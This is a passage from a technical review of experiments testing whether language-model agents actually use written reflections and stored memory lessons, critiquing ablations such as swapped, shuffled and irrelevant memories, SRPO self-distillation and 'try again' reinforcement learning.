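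An accuracy of 30% is plausible. In *BenchTrace*, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each gave a fully correct account of the failure in less than 30% of recorded attempts.

Checking whether a reflection names the right object takes little work, and it would have caught all 121 failures in the ALFWorld logs. But this check would also pass GPT-4o-mini's reflections, most of which didn't help, and the original mug reflection, which named both objects but attributed the failure to the order of the search. A stricter grader would compare the reflection with the log to check whether the identified step caused the failure and whether the new plan would avoid it.

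That judgement is difficult even for strong models. Two of them labelled the failures in *BenchTrace*, and on ALFWorld they agreed only modestly on failure type (κ = 0.40), so a human expert resolved the conflicts. Grading should also happen before anyone sees the second attempt, because a diagnosis looks more convincing once the agent has succeeded.

An agent may diagnose its easiest failures best, so sorting the matched reflections by accuracy afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. An experimenter could retry each failed task twice, once with the agent's own reflection and once with a diagnosis that a person has checked against the log. The difference would show how much worse the agent performs when it relies on its own diagnosis.

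## Replacing stored lessons with irrelevant text in agents that learn across tasks

The stuck ALFWorld agent happened to read critiques that never named the right object. Zhao and colleagues created a similar mismatch on purpose in agents that carry memories over to new tasks. They replaced the stored text with unrelated facts or strings of symbols and measured how many tasks the agents still solved. Replacing records of past actions often lowered success sharply, while replacing written lessons usually changed it little.

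### Four agents and two kinds of memory

Zhao and colleagues distinguish raw from condensed experience. Raw experience is a record of the actions and observations in an earlier, successful attempt. Condensed experience is a lesson that a language model writes after reviewing successes and failures. After the mug task, the raw experience would list every command up to switching on the lamp, and the condensed experience might be "find the light source before picking up the object".

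The experiments use four agents:

- The agent in *ExpeL* practises on a set of training tasks, then faces the test tasks with a fixed memory of successful records and general insights.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet revises a short list of heuristics, partial solutions and code fragments after every task, and also looks up its answers to the three most similar past questions.
- The agent in *ReasoningBank* (2025) stores only lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice.
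- The system in *G-Memory* (2025) serves a team of agents and gives them both general insights and records of how earlier teams worked.

Zhao and colleagues used 13 language models and nine environments to test agents that learn across tasks. Each agent's software adds stored memories to the prompt for a new task.

### What the replacements looked like

The paper illustrates its controls with a HotPotQA-style question about why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died. ExpeL answers such questions by searching Wikipedia. Its memory supplies a record of an earlier question, in which the agent looked up two men to find out which died first. It also supplies two lessons, one to check the exact name when search results are ambiguous and the other to add a role or relationship to a search that keeps failing.

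| Control | Applied to | What the agent reads instead |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Records or lessons | The introductory line, with nothing under it |
| Shuffle | Records | The same steps out of order, starting with the verdict that the answer was correct |
| Irrelevant | Records | A question about where Clara Novello's father was born, then searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes" |
| Corrupt | Lessons | The same two lessons, with error markers in place of some words |
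| Irrelevant | Lessons | "Literature contains various genres and styles" and "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | Lessons | Dots, asterisks and dollar signs |

The irrelevant lessons in this example are plain facts, but an appendix describes them as summaries from an unrelated task. The main text describes the replacement as generic and task-agnostic, which fits the printed facts better. The choice affects what the control measures, because facts about art are irrelevant text, whereas a real lesson from another task is much closer to a swapped reflection and might still help. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test such agents within a single benchmark, where a lesson from one task may well suit the next.

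The printed example of a corrupted lesson is also milder than the appendix's description, which mentions reversing causes and effects or changing conditions. A reader can still tell from the example that the agent should look up the exact name to verify someone's identity. If the score stays the same, the model may have worked out the original advice from the corrupted text.

The irrelevant record is misleading because its question and actions don't belong together. The agent sees an example in which the response to "what is the place of birth" is "yes". An agent that imitates its examples could do worse with this record than with none. The empty control avoids this problem because it removes the good example and puts nothing in its place.

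The two original lessons are already generic. They would fit almost any question that requires a Wikipedia search, and an experienced user could have written them before the agent attempted anything. Replacing them with facts about art therefore removes general advice rather than a diagnosis of the agent's mistakes.

### What happened to the scores

Zhao and colleagues present most of their results as bar charts, but they report enough exact numbers to show the pattern. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved or questions answered correctly.

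| Agent, model and test | Original memory | Lessons altered | Records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62 | 63 to 65 | 63 to 65 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 48 | 44 to 47 | 43 to 47 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60 | 56 to 60 | 55 to 60 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 37 | 34 to 44 | 41 to 42 |
| ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6, HotPotQA | 53 | 47 to 56 | Larger changes |
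| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, ALFWorld | 78.4 | 77.6 (filler) | 47.8 (irrelevant) |
| G-Memory, GPT-5.2, ALFWorld | 75.4 | Small, inconsistent changes | 47.0 (shuffled) |

2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are question sets that, like HotPotQA, require combining facts from several articles.

G-Memory provides the clearest contrast. On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, the percentages correspond to 105 successes with the original memory, 104 with symbols in place of the lessons and 64 with irrelevant records. The drop of 41 successes with irrelevant records is far too large to be due to chance. However, the team with symbols still had its original records, which may already have shown everything the lessons recommended.

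The size of that loss doesn't measure how much the right records had helped. G-Memory uses records that people selected in advance, which the irrelevant ones replaced, and records that the agents collect as they work. When Zhao and colleagues removed the collected records, success fell by only 6.8 points, or about nine tasks. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the collected records reduced the number of completed tasks by 38. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a scrambled example does more harm than a missing one. An agent that copies a shuffled record may try to switch on the lamp before it has found the mug.

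In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, emptying the records lowered scores about as much as replacing them with irrelevant ones. The original records must therefore have been useful, and harm from irrelevant records can't explain the whole drop in scores after replacement.

It is less clear whether the way records and lessons are written explains why agents use records better. ExpeL retrieves up to six full records for a HotPotQA question, which take up much more of the prompt than a few lines of advice. The records also come only from successful attempts, while the lessons draw on failures too. A fairer comparison would give one agent the record of a successful attempt and another agent a lesson of equal length based on the same attempt.

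### How large an effect could go unnoticed

With 100 questions, chance alone moves a score by several points. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For ExpeL's 62% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, this is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 percentage points.

Because both versions of the agent answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Suppose that happens on 20 questions, with the agent right on 11 using the altered lessons and on 9 using the originals. The altered lessons then score two points higher, and the standard error of the difference is √20, or about 4.5. The 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +11, so the result is compatible with the original lessons being worth seven points. The same reasoning applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose worst result with altered lessons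 was six points below its normal score.

Across the two Qwen models and two question sets, the altered lessons scored an average of 0.25 points above the originals, so the original lessons probably had no large benefit on these questions. However, the 16 altered scores reuse the same few sets of questions, so they are far from 16 independent tests.

The altered records also averaged 0.33 points above the originals. Memory of any kind seems to have been useless here, which limits what we can learn from the comparison about lessons in particular. A drug trial has the same problem when neither the new drug nor a proven one beats the placebo, because the patients or measurements may have been unsuitable for detecting any benefit. ALFWorld is a better test because the records made a large difference there, but the lessons did not.

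An agent's success rate can also stay the same when its behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues define faithful use of a memory as a change in behaviour when the memory changes, but their main measure is the share of tasks completed. An agent with altered lessons could search in a different order and still complete as many tasks. It could also solve a different set of tasks of the same size.

### Why symbols could do better than nothing

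ReasoningBank stores no action records that could overshadow its lessons. Zhao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of WebArena tasks (187 on shopping, 182 in a content management system, 106 on a copy of Reddit and 109 on a map). Deleting the lessons hurt performance in all four groups, while replacing them barely did. Corrupting the lessons also made little difference, and some altered versions even raised success. Altering the lessons had similarly little effect with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro.

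The drop after deletion is probably real. If memory had no effect, all four groups would still fall by chance about once in 16 times, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, the developers' own account, adds support by reporting that the agent beat agents without memory by 8.3% on WebArena with the same Gemini model.

Since symbols preserve most of the benefit, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a text block. One such feature could be the wording around the lessons in ExpeL's prompt, which presents them as experience from a similar task, to be used as references. That wording stays when symbols replace the lessons, and it could encourage the model to plan more carefully. ReasoningBank may also handle symbols differently from an empty memory. According to *reasoning bank*, a third-party review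 of its code, the WebArena agent adds the memory file to its instructions only if the file isn't empty, so a file of symbols would be added.

If the agent does as well with the empty control as with real lessons, the heading accounts for the gain. If it does as badly as with no memory section, the gain requires some text under the heading. An experimenter could also delete only the heading to test whether the lessons help without it.

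The content may affect individual tasks even when the totals match. Zhao and colleagues collected the tasks that ReasoningBank solved without lessons but failed with them. They report percentages for each type of error, and the smallest counts that fit Gemini's percentages are 31, 22, 15 and 16, or 84 tasks in all. Because the agent scored higher with lessons in every group, there must be at least 88 tasks that it failed without lessons but solved with them. The outcome therefore changed on at least 172 of the 584 tasks, or 29%.

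Some of this turnover is ordinary variation between runs, but it is also possible that the heading helps generally, while the lessons cause the agent to solve some tasks and fail about as many others. Symbols would then match the lessons in total success, even though the agent had read the lessons and acted on them.

### Whether the lessons are too vague

Zhao and colleagues offer three reasons why agents make little use of lessons: the lessons are vague or fit the task poorly, the model gives them little weight, and some tasks don't need them. To support the first reason, they sorted the failures that appeared only when ReasoningBank had its lessons. The ranges below cover the four groups of WebArena tasks.

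| Model | Drawn away from the user's goal | Relied on a wrong assumption about the site | Reached a conclusion too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19–45% | 27–33% | 23–50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62–79% | 8–13% | 13–29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61–87% | 0–11% | 7–39% |

These errors count against the claim that agents disregard lessons, since a lesson can't distract an agent that ignores it. In one published example, a user asks for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with lessons types a query without pressing Enter and sees unrelated products. It then cites a stored lesson about incomplete search results and tells the user that the results include no such chargers. The agent without lessons presses Enter and finds them. The lesson clearly influenced the first agent's response, although the missing keystroke may have caused its failure to find the chargers.

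Another case appears to have the verdicts reversed. The user asks how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. With lessons, the agent chooses an order dated October 2022 and reports $2,126.32, citing a lesson that it doesn't need to open the details when the total is visible. The evaluation marks this as a failure on the grounds that the answer lacks the full amount. Without lessons, the agent reports $365.42 for a different order and passes. But a third case in the same paper shows that this second order is dated May 2023, so the user could not have cancelled it in 2022.

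ReasoningBank uses a language model to judge whether it succeeded, and the printed verdicts read like the output of such a judge. If the same verdicts were used to select tasks for the error table, some of the failures attributed to lessons may not be failures.

The third case is about the most recent "processing" order. The agent with lessons picks a cancelled order, but its printed reasoning never mentions a lesson. Any two runs will differ on some tasks, so a few failures would appear only in the run with lessons even if the agent never read the lessons. The three categories all attribute the failure to the lesson, with no category for chance differences between runs.

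The table also leaves out the tasks that lessons helped to solve. The table is reasonable evidence that lessons can mislead, which agrees with *Hippo* (2026), where agents improved as their memories grew but later fell below their score with no memory. It does not show that vague wording is why replacing the lessons made so little difference.

Other work disagrees about whether lessons are a weaker form of memory than records of past actions. *ReasoningBank* claims better results than memories that store raw action records, and *REM* (2026), on memory in coding agents, cites a finding that abstract procedures transfer to new tasks more reliably than detailed records. In tests on the *ExpeL* project page, insights alone scored 36% on HotPotQA, against 31% for records alone. Insights scored 50% on ALFWorld and 37% on WebShop, against 55% and 38% for records. These figures would make sense if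 sensible search habits help more with Wikipedia questions and a worked example of which commands to issue helps more with household tasks. But gaps of five points are within the range of chance for tests of this size.

### Whether the model gives lessons too little weight

Zhao and colleagues used a simplified form of integrated gradients, a method for estimating how strongly each part of an input affects a model's output. They divided ExpeL's ALFWorld prompt into the instructions, the lessons, the records and the current attempt. For each token, they calculated how sensitive the model's prediction was to a tiny change in the token's numerical representation, then averaged the results for each part.

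In Qwen3-32B, the lessons scored low in every layer, the records had a moderate, stable influence, and the current attempt dominated the later layers. Four smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model has a built-in bias towards nearby context that suppresses lessons.

However, they calculated these scores only for the last action of each attempt. In the mug task, that action is switching on the lamp, when the agent is already beside it with the mug in hand. A lesson about where to search would have had its effect many steps earlier, and by the end the current attempt contains everything the agent needs. Calculating the scores for the first action, when the current attempt is still almost blank, would test the explanation much better.

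The method also measures the effect of a small change, while the replacement experiments change the whole text. A model could be insensitive to slight changes in a sentence and still act differently if the sentence recommended something else. The lesson slot's score in the early layers rose when the slot was empty, so a high score does not mean that the model has found useful content.

If nearby text matters most, a lesson might help more when it arrives just before the decision it concerns. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, tested this by letting the agent ask for stored experience in the middle of a task. They compared this with supplying no stored experience, supplying it once at the start, and supplying it at every step. Letting the agent ask gave the best results in nearly all settings, across seven models,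 four memory systems and tests that included ALFWorld and WebShop.

Zhao and colleagues then withheld experience when the agent asked for it, and performance fell. Supplying experience at random moments did not produce a comparable gain. The agents also tended to ask when they were uncertain, which the researchers measured by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any text in the prompt will work, because the random arrangement supplied the same kind of text. But the follow-up varied only the timing of the text, not its content. Answering the agent's requests with symbols would show whether it needed the lesson or only a cue to stop and think.

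### Whether some tasks leave lessons nothing to add

Zhao and colleagues think the results were flat on question sets such as 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue because the model already knew enough. But ExpeL with Qwen3-32B got 38 of 100 questions wrong on the first set and 52 on the second, so its knowledge and Wikipedia searches were often not enough.

The memories may instead have lacked what those questions required. A record of how the agent found out which of two men died first has no information about the death of a Grand Duke's wife. It can show how to search, but a capable model may already be able to do that. If so, the agent does need help with the questions it misses, but general advice and records of other questions don't provide it.

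Comparing the agent with a version that has no memory and no search tool would help distinguish these accounts. If that version still answered most of the questions, the model's own knowledge would be enough for those. If its score fell sharply, the agent was relying on its searches, and the altered memories made no difference because it could search well without them.

### Lessons for new tasks and reflections for a retry

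Researchers often group Reflexion with agents that learn across tasks. *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) lists it beside ExpeL as a method that accumulates experience in words, while *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, treats reuse in a later attempt at the same problem as the shortest-range reuse of experience. How far an agent carries its experience affects what a replacement experiment can show.

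A reflection for a retry can record that the lamp is on desk 1, but a lesson for new tasks has to leave that out because the next room will have a different layout. The remaining advice, such as to find the light source first, is close to a generic reflection. Comparing such lessons with facts about art therefore tests general advice against irrelevant text. A small difference between the two agrees with the exam experiment by Renze and Guven, in which general advice added less than a point for eight of the nine models.

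An agent starting a new task has not yet failed at it, so deleting a stored lesson can't remove the information that the last attempt failed. The failure signal therefore plays no part in the results of Zhao and colleagues.

Their experiments do not show that a retrying agent would do equally well with a swapped reflection. A good reflection names particular objects and places, and in that respect it is more like an action record than a general lesson. The team completed 41 fewer household tasks when the records in G-Memory were replaced.

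ExpeL uses both kinds of memory. During practice, it may retry a failed task up to three times with reflections, and it then distils the attempts into insights for new tasks. It gets only one attempt at each test task. According to the *ExpeL* project page, the agent scored 59% on ALFWorld with that single attempt, compared with 54% for Reflexion with repeated attempts, and the two were within a point of each other on HotPotQA. Zhao and colleagues altered the insights and records that ExpeL reads at test time. Replacing the reflections during practice and counting the practice tasks solved on a retry would have tested the other kind of memory.

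## Swapped, generic and outcome-only reflections in training

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, who altered the memories that agents read at test time, Liu and colleagues altered the reflections that a model learns from in training. They used swapped reflections, a generic reflection and a bare statement of the outcome. At test time, the model reads no reflection and gets no second try. The experiment therefore measures what a model can learn from reflections in training, which may differ from how a reflection in the prompt affects a retry.

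### How a reflection trains the model

The method, SRPO, starts like Reflexion, with an attempt, an outcome and a written reflection of two to five bullet points, averaging about 92 tokens. It then adds the reflection to the start of the original prompt and uses this longer prompt to grade a new attempt that the model makes without the reflection. A Reflexion agent would instead use the longer prompt to try again.

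For the grading, the software runs the model over the new attempt with the reflection in its prompt, and compares the result with the probabilities the model gave without it. Liu and colleagues call the model with the reflection the teacher and the model without it the student, although both have the same weights. For a problem *x*, a reflection *p* and a token *a(t)* in the student's answer, the reward is

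r(t) = log π(a(t) | p, x, earlier tokens) − log π(a(t) | x, earlier tokens),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the token. The reward is positive if the reflection makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

Suppose the student must find the area of a triangle with base 4 and height 3, and starts with "4 × 3", without halving the product. The student gave the "4" a probability of 0.6. With the correct formula in the prompt, the teacher gives it only 0.1, so the reward is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. SRPO subtracts the average reward over the whole answer from each token's reward, then adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. After enough training, the student should answer roughly as if it had a reflection in its prompt.

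This reward does not check whether the student's answer is correct. The student can get information about the outcome only through the reflection, which is about an earlier attempt. If the mistake in the earlier attempt was forgetting to halve the product and the mistake in the new one is misreading the height, a diagnosis of the first won't help much with the second. A reflection that includes the correct working would help with both.

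In the abstract on the conference website, Liu and colleagues describe the training differently, saying that the model learns from complete answers written with the reflection in view. In the full paper, a variant that learned from the teacher's answers did worse than the main method.

### Seven versions of the reflection

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different texts in the teacher's prompt and tested it on WebShop and the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. They used the length-matched swap within a batch, the generic template and the one-sentence outcome described earlier. They also scrambled the words within each sentence of the matched reflection in one version and reordered its bullet points in another.

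| What the teacher read | AIME'24 | Share of full gain | WebShop | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reflection | 73.3% | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |
| Generic template | 67.8% | 27% | 57.2% | 29% |
| Outcome only | 67.2% | 19% | 56.8% | 25% |
| Matched, bullets reordered | 66.8% | 13% | 56.1% | 18% |
| Swapped reflection | 66.5% | 9% | 55.8% | 15% |
| Matched, words scrambled | 66.2% | 5% | 55.4% | 11% |
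| No reflection | 65.8% | 0% | 54.2% | 0% |

Compared with no reflection, a matched reflection added 7.5 points on AIME'24 and 10.5 on WebShop. The outcome alone added 1.4 and 2.6 points, about 19% and 25% of those gains.

Taken at face value, these results are strong evidence that specific content matters. The swapped reflections looked just like the matched ones but provided almost no benefit. GPT-4 examined 200 pairs and found task-relevant information in 78–91% of the matched reflections, depending on the type of information, and in 8–15% of the swapped ones.

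However, the swap can change the reported outcome as well as the diagnosis, because SRPO also writes reflections about successful attempts. If half the attempts in a batch succeed, about half of the random swaps will pair a failed attempt with a reflection on a success, or the reverse. The teacher therefore often receives a false account of the outcome along with irrelevant advice.

The published description of the swap also seems to contain an error. The procedure draws a different problem *j*, but the formula for the new prompt still combines reflection *i* with problem *i*, and the length-matching rule compares reflection *i* with itself. Taken literally, the formula would leave every reflection with its original problem. This is probably a typo, because the swapped version scored well below the matched one, but only the code can show which swap was used.

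### A difference of two problems

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 6.8-point gap between matched and swapped reflections is therefore about two problems.

Liu and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs and reported a spread of 0.8 points for the matched version and 1.0 for the swapped one. If these figures are right, the gap between the two versions is too large to come from luck in a few runs. But the repeated runs were tested on the same problems, and a model that improved on two of them could gain nothing on the next year's exam.

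The reported spreads seem to leave out this uncertainty. If a model always solved 22 particular problems and never solved the other eight, its scores on new sets of 30 drawn from the same mix of easy and hard problems would have a spread of about 8 points. The paper's spreads are also inconsistent. For the same AIME'24 score, the spread is 1.4 points in the main results and 0.8 in the reflection experiment. For WebShop, it is 0.8 in the main results and 1.5 in the reflection experiment.

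WebShop is better evidence because it has many more tasks. The gap there is 8.9 points, almost four times its standard error if the reported spreads are standard errors.

The smaller differences are much less certain. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the effect of the outcome sentence runs from −1.5 to 4.3 points on AIME'24 and from −2.4 to 7.6 on WebShop. Its share of the full gain, estimated at 19% and 25%, could therefore be zero or more than half. The order of the generic, outcome-only and swapped versions is also uncertain, since at most 1.4 points separate them on either test.

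### Reflections written with the answer key

The paper's sample reflection states the answer to its triangle problem. An agent retrying the problem could copy that answer, but copying can't explain SRPO's scores in the same way, because the test problems are supposed to differ from the training problems.

A leaked answer can still improve training. A teacher that has the correct area in its prompt will favour tokens that lead to that area, whether or not the reflection identifies a mistake. The student then learns from something close to a worked solution. The 7.5-point gain combines this effect with any benefit of the diagnosis, and none of the seven versions separates the two by giving the teacher only the answer from the reflection.

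In SRPO's general description, the model writes its reflection from the problem, the attempt and the outcome. In the paper's case study, though, the prompt also includes the correct option, B, and an instruction not to reveal it. The problem is a trick question about a cook who puts ice cubes in a frying pan over several minutes. It asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute, and the realistic answer is zero because they melt.

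Qwen3-8B had answered 20, which is wrong. Its reflection recommends averaging over four minutes, which the model had already done, then states that the total is 20 and that the cubes stay in the pan unless the problem mentions melting. The reflection thus argues for the same wrong answer. Liu and colleagues present it as correcting a systematic mistake, but a teacher given this reflection would probably push the student further towards 20.

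Most reflections may be better than this one. Two doctoral students rated 100 of them and judged 68–74% effective and 8–10% harmful. Removing the 8% with the lowest automatic ratings raised the AIME'24 score by only 0.3 points. Among the reflections that failed to help, 42% offered only generic advice and 35% misidentified the cause of the failure.

Liu and colleagues also found a strong correlation (r = 0.72) between a language model's ratings of how helpful reflections were and how much those reflections improved the next attempt. This correlation does not separate diagnosis from leakage either, because a reflection that states the answer would look very helpful and the next attempt would probably succeed.

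According to the paper, the rated reflections came from "the AIME'24 training set", but the exam has only 30 problems and is used as the test. If the model had trained on reflections about those problems, their answers could have leaked into its weights. The phrase probably refers to the training data for the mathematics experiment, since a search found no eight-token sequence shared by that data and the exam.

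### Reordering the bullet points

Reordering the bullets removed most of the gain, 6.5 of 7.5 points on AIME'24 and 8.6 of 10.5 on WebShop. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reflection helps because of the information it contains. In the triangle example, the teacher would still have the base, height, formula and answer after reordering.

Some of the reordered reflections probably didn't change. A random shuffle leaves two bullets in their original order half the time and three bullets a sixth of the time. If reflections with two, three, four and five bullets are equally common, about 18% would stay unchanged. Those reflections could account for the reordered version's entire gain over no reflection, in which case the ones with a new order gave no benefit.

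Liu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the coherent structure of the reasoning. That could be true of a reflection whose later points depend on earlier ones, but it is less convincing for a list of separate tips.

Placing the same reflection after the problem also lowered the scores, to 68.5% and 57.4%, which removed about two-thirds of the gain. Changing the reflection's author had a much smaller effect. Reflections on the right task written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, kept about three-quarters of the gain.

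If these results are accurate, SRPO depends heavily on how the text is arranged as well as on what it says. Alternatively, the versions may have differed in a way the paper does not describe. Anyone who takes the swap as proof that relevant content is necessary must also accept that reordering its bullets makes the same content nearly useless.

### An unexplained gain without reflections

The version with no reflection is also puzzling, because the teacher and student then have the same prompt and weights. They give every token the same probability, so every reward is zero. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that, in a closely related method, a teacher with the same prompt, settings and initial weights as its student initially provides no training signal.

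The model should therefore have stayed at its starting score, but it reached 65.8% on AIME'24. The starting score is 45.0% in the main results but 60.0% in the comparison of model sizes, for the same method and model size. Training without reflections thus added either 20.8 or 5.8 points, and matched reflections added another 7.5.

Something else must have contributed, possibly Qwen3's optional thinking mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of thought before answering. A teacher in thinking mode could have something to teach a student that answers directly, even with no reflection. The paper does not report that the two used different modes.

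If every version had the same extra component, subtracting the no-reflection score still fairly estimates a reflection's effect. But it's hard to be sure of that without knowing what the component was. The results table also lists "no reflection" and "direct retry" as separate baselines with identical scores and spreads, which suggests that they are the same run.

Two of the model names raise further doubts about the reporting. Liu and colleagues give results for Qwen3-1.5B and Qwen3-72B, but the standard Qwen3 models released in 2025 have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The older Qwen2.5 family includes both reported sizes. The reflection experiment probably isn't affected, because its matched scores equal those of the 8-billion-parameter model. There seems to be no independent replication.

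### Teachers with the wrong solution

Related experiments swap worked solutions instead of reflections, with very different results. In on-policy self-distillation, a model again acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a reference solution and grades each token of the student's answer. The solution contains no diagnosis of the student's mistakes because its author never saw the attempt.

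In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with either the correct solution or a solution to another problem, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student. The table includes HMMT, another mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| What the teacher read | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | MATH-500 |
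|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 25.0% | 19.7% | 13.1% | 84.7% |
| Correct solution | 66.7% | 49.2% | 30.6% | 91.5% |
| Another problem's solution | 71.9% | 61.7% | 42.2% | 94.4% |

The wrong solution did better on all four tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 5.2-point lead there is less than two problems and would be weak evidence on its own. It led by about 12 points on the other two competitions, which are the same size. Its lead on MATH-500 was smaller, but that test has many more problems.

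Shrestha and Tessier also analysed how training changed the student's predictions. The changes were more like the model's own behaviour in thinking mode than the effect of the reference solution. The unrelated solution may therefore have served as an example of careful mathematical writing and brought out an ability the model already had. The student could learn this from the teacher without learning anything about the particular problem.

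When the teacher used thinking mode, giving it the correct solution made little difference. Students averaged 59.4% across the four tests when the teacher was given the correct solution and 60.3% when it was given none.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The teacher used thinking mode, the student practised by answering directly, and the researchers tested the student in thinking mode on 384 problems. After 100 training steps, its accuracy had risen as follows:

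- 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference
- 1.7 points when it had the answer to another problem
- 2.4 points when it had the correct answer
- 3.1 points when it had a polished solution

The polished solution beat no reference by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but the difference was not significant after correction for comparing six kinds of reference. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, a full record of the reasoning beat no reference by 2.0 points after 50 steps. By step 100, every version of that model that Zhang and colleagues tracked scored below the untrained model, though the drop was smaller with the full record.

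Two other papers suggest that giving a teacher more information does not reliably make it better. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* compares full solutions, bare answers and unrelated problems with their solutions, and finds no steady improvement as the teacher's information becomes more detailed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes losses of up to 17% in thinking models whose teachers had extra information.

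These experiments show that unrelated text can teach a model a great deal, so a control with swapped text may not score close to a control with no text. They do not refute SRPO's result, because a reflection on the student's own attempt differs from a reference solution. A short list of tips about number theory may also be a poor example of how to solve a geometry problem, while a complete solution to any problem shows what good reasoning looks like.

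### Rewarding the model for trying again

SRPO's outcome sentence added little. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* describes another kind of training, "unary feedback as observation" (UFO), which made much better use of the same information and raised accuracy by up to 14%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for a single correct answer and tends to make its outputs less varied. The researchers wanted to correct this side effect. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, two independent attempts will match at least 81% of the time. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-3B gave the same answer five times in a row on about 70% of the problems it failed to solve in five turns. In one published run on a letter puzzle, it repeated a faulty calculation in all five attempts.

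UFO turns each problem into a conversation. After a wrong answer, the software adds a request to try again and keeps the earlier attempts in the prompt. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or runs out of turns, usually five. A correct answer earns a reward that halves with each further turn, and the model loses some reward for repeating itself.

In the table, "ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on single answers. Each score is the percentage of problems from a mathematics set that the model solved within five attempts.

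| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 53.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 86.7% | 92.2% |

The baseline, the model with ordinary training, produced five independent answers to each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct. Extra attempts alone therefore can't explain UFO's advantage of 5.5 to 10.9 points. But at test time the UFO model also had its earlier answers and the requests to try again in its prompt, so the comparison combines the effect of different training with the effect of that extra information.

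A further experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the notice. The researchers gave models five turns in both training and testing, with either the request to try again or a blank message between turns. The request raised peak performance by more than 8%, and its wording made little difference. This may understate the value of knowing that an answer was wrong. Since the conversation ends after a correct answer, a model could learn that even a blank message means its answer was wrong.

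The penalty for repetition probably explains part of UFO's gain, because it directly encourages the model to change its answer. The share of distinct answers rose from about 80% to over 90% during training. Changing answers did not carry over equally well to every subject. On GPQA, where four different answers are enough to solve any question, Qwen2.5-3B solved only 52.3% after UFO, compared with 50.1% after ordinary training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, UFO raised the score from 66.8% to 85.2%.

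In some of the printed runs, the model does more than choose a different answer. One problem asks for the sum of all positive integers *n* for which (*n* + 18)/*n* is an integer. The trained model first answered "18 and 1", then listed all six divisors of 18, and finally added them to get 39. It made both corrections from feedback that indicated only that its answers were wrong, not that divisors were missing or that the question asked for a sum.

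In another run, the model found the right value for an unknown in a matrix, but its formula for the inverse was wrong. UFO rewards the final answer, so it would have rewarded this attempt too.

### Why a notice helps one method more than the other

The two results are compatible because the notice has a different role in each method. SRPO gives the notice that the previous attempt was wrong only to the teacher, which grades the student's answer. The notice doesn't indicate which tokens to prefer, so the student can learn little from it. At test time, there is no notice or second attempt.

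In UFO, the same model reads the notice and answers next. If its answer is correct, a checker rewards it, and training strengthens whatever revision led to that answer. The written feedback contains no diagnosis, but computing the reward requires the correct answer to every training problem. The tests also measure different skills, since SRPO's model has to solve a problem in one attempt and UFO's model can use up to five.

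Liu and colleagues' results show that the same information can be more useful as a reward. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without any reflection. The model reached 68.0% on AIME'24, slightly above the 67.2% for SRPO with only the outcome sentence. On WebShop, however, GRPO scored 51.2%, below SRPO with no reflection. When a task requires many actions, a single verdict at the end gives little indication of which action to change.

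UFO compared a blank message with the request to try again. This measured the value of a failure notice but did not test whether a diagnosis would add to it, so the results do not show that a reflection would be unnecessary in that setting.

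## Why the experiments disagree and how a full test would be built

The experiments on reflections are hard to compare because few used the same controls. Two recent ones also come from related settings. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how a written lesson affects a model's choice between two tools, and *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) replaced an agent's saved notes partway through a task. The table shows which conditions each main experiment included.

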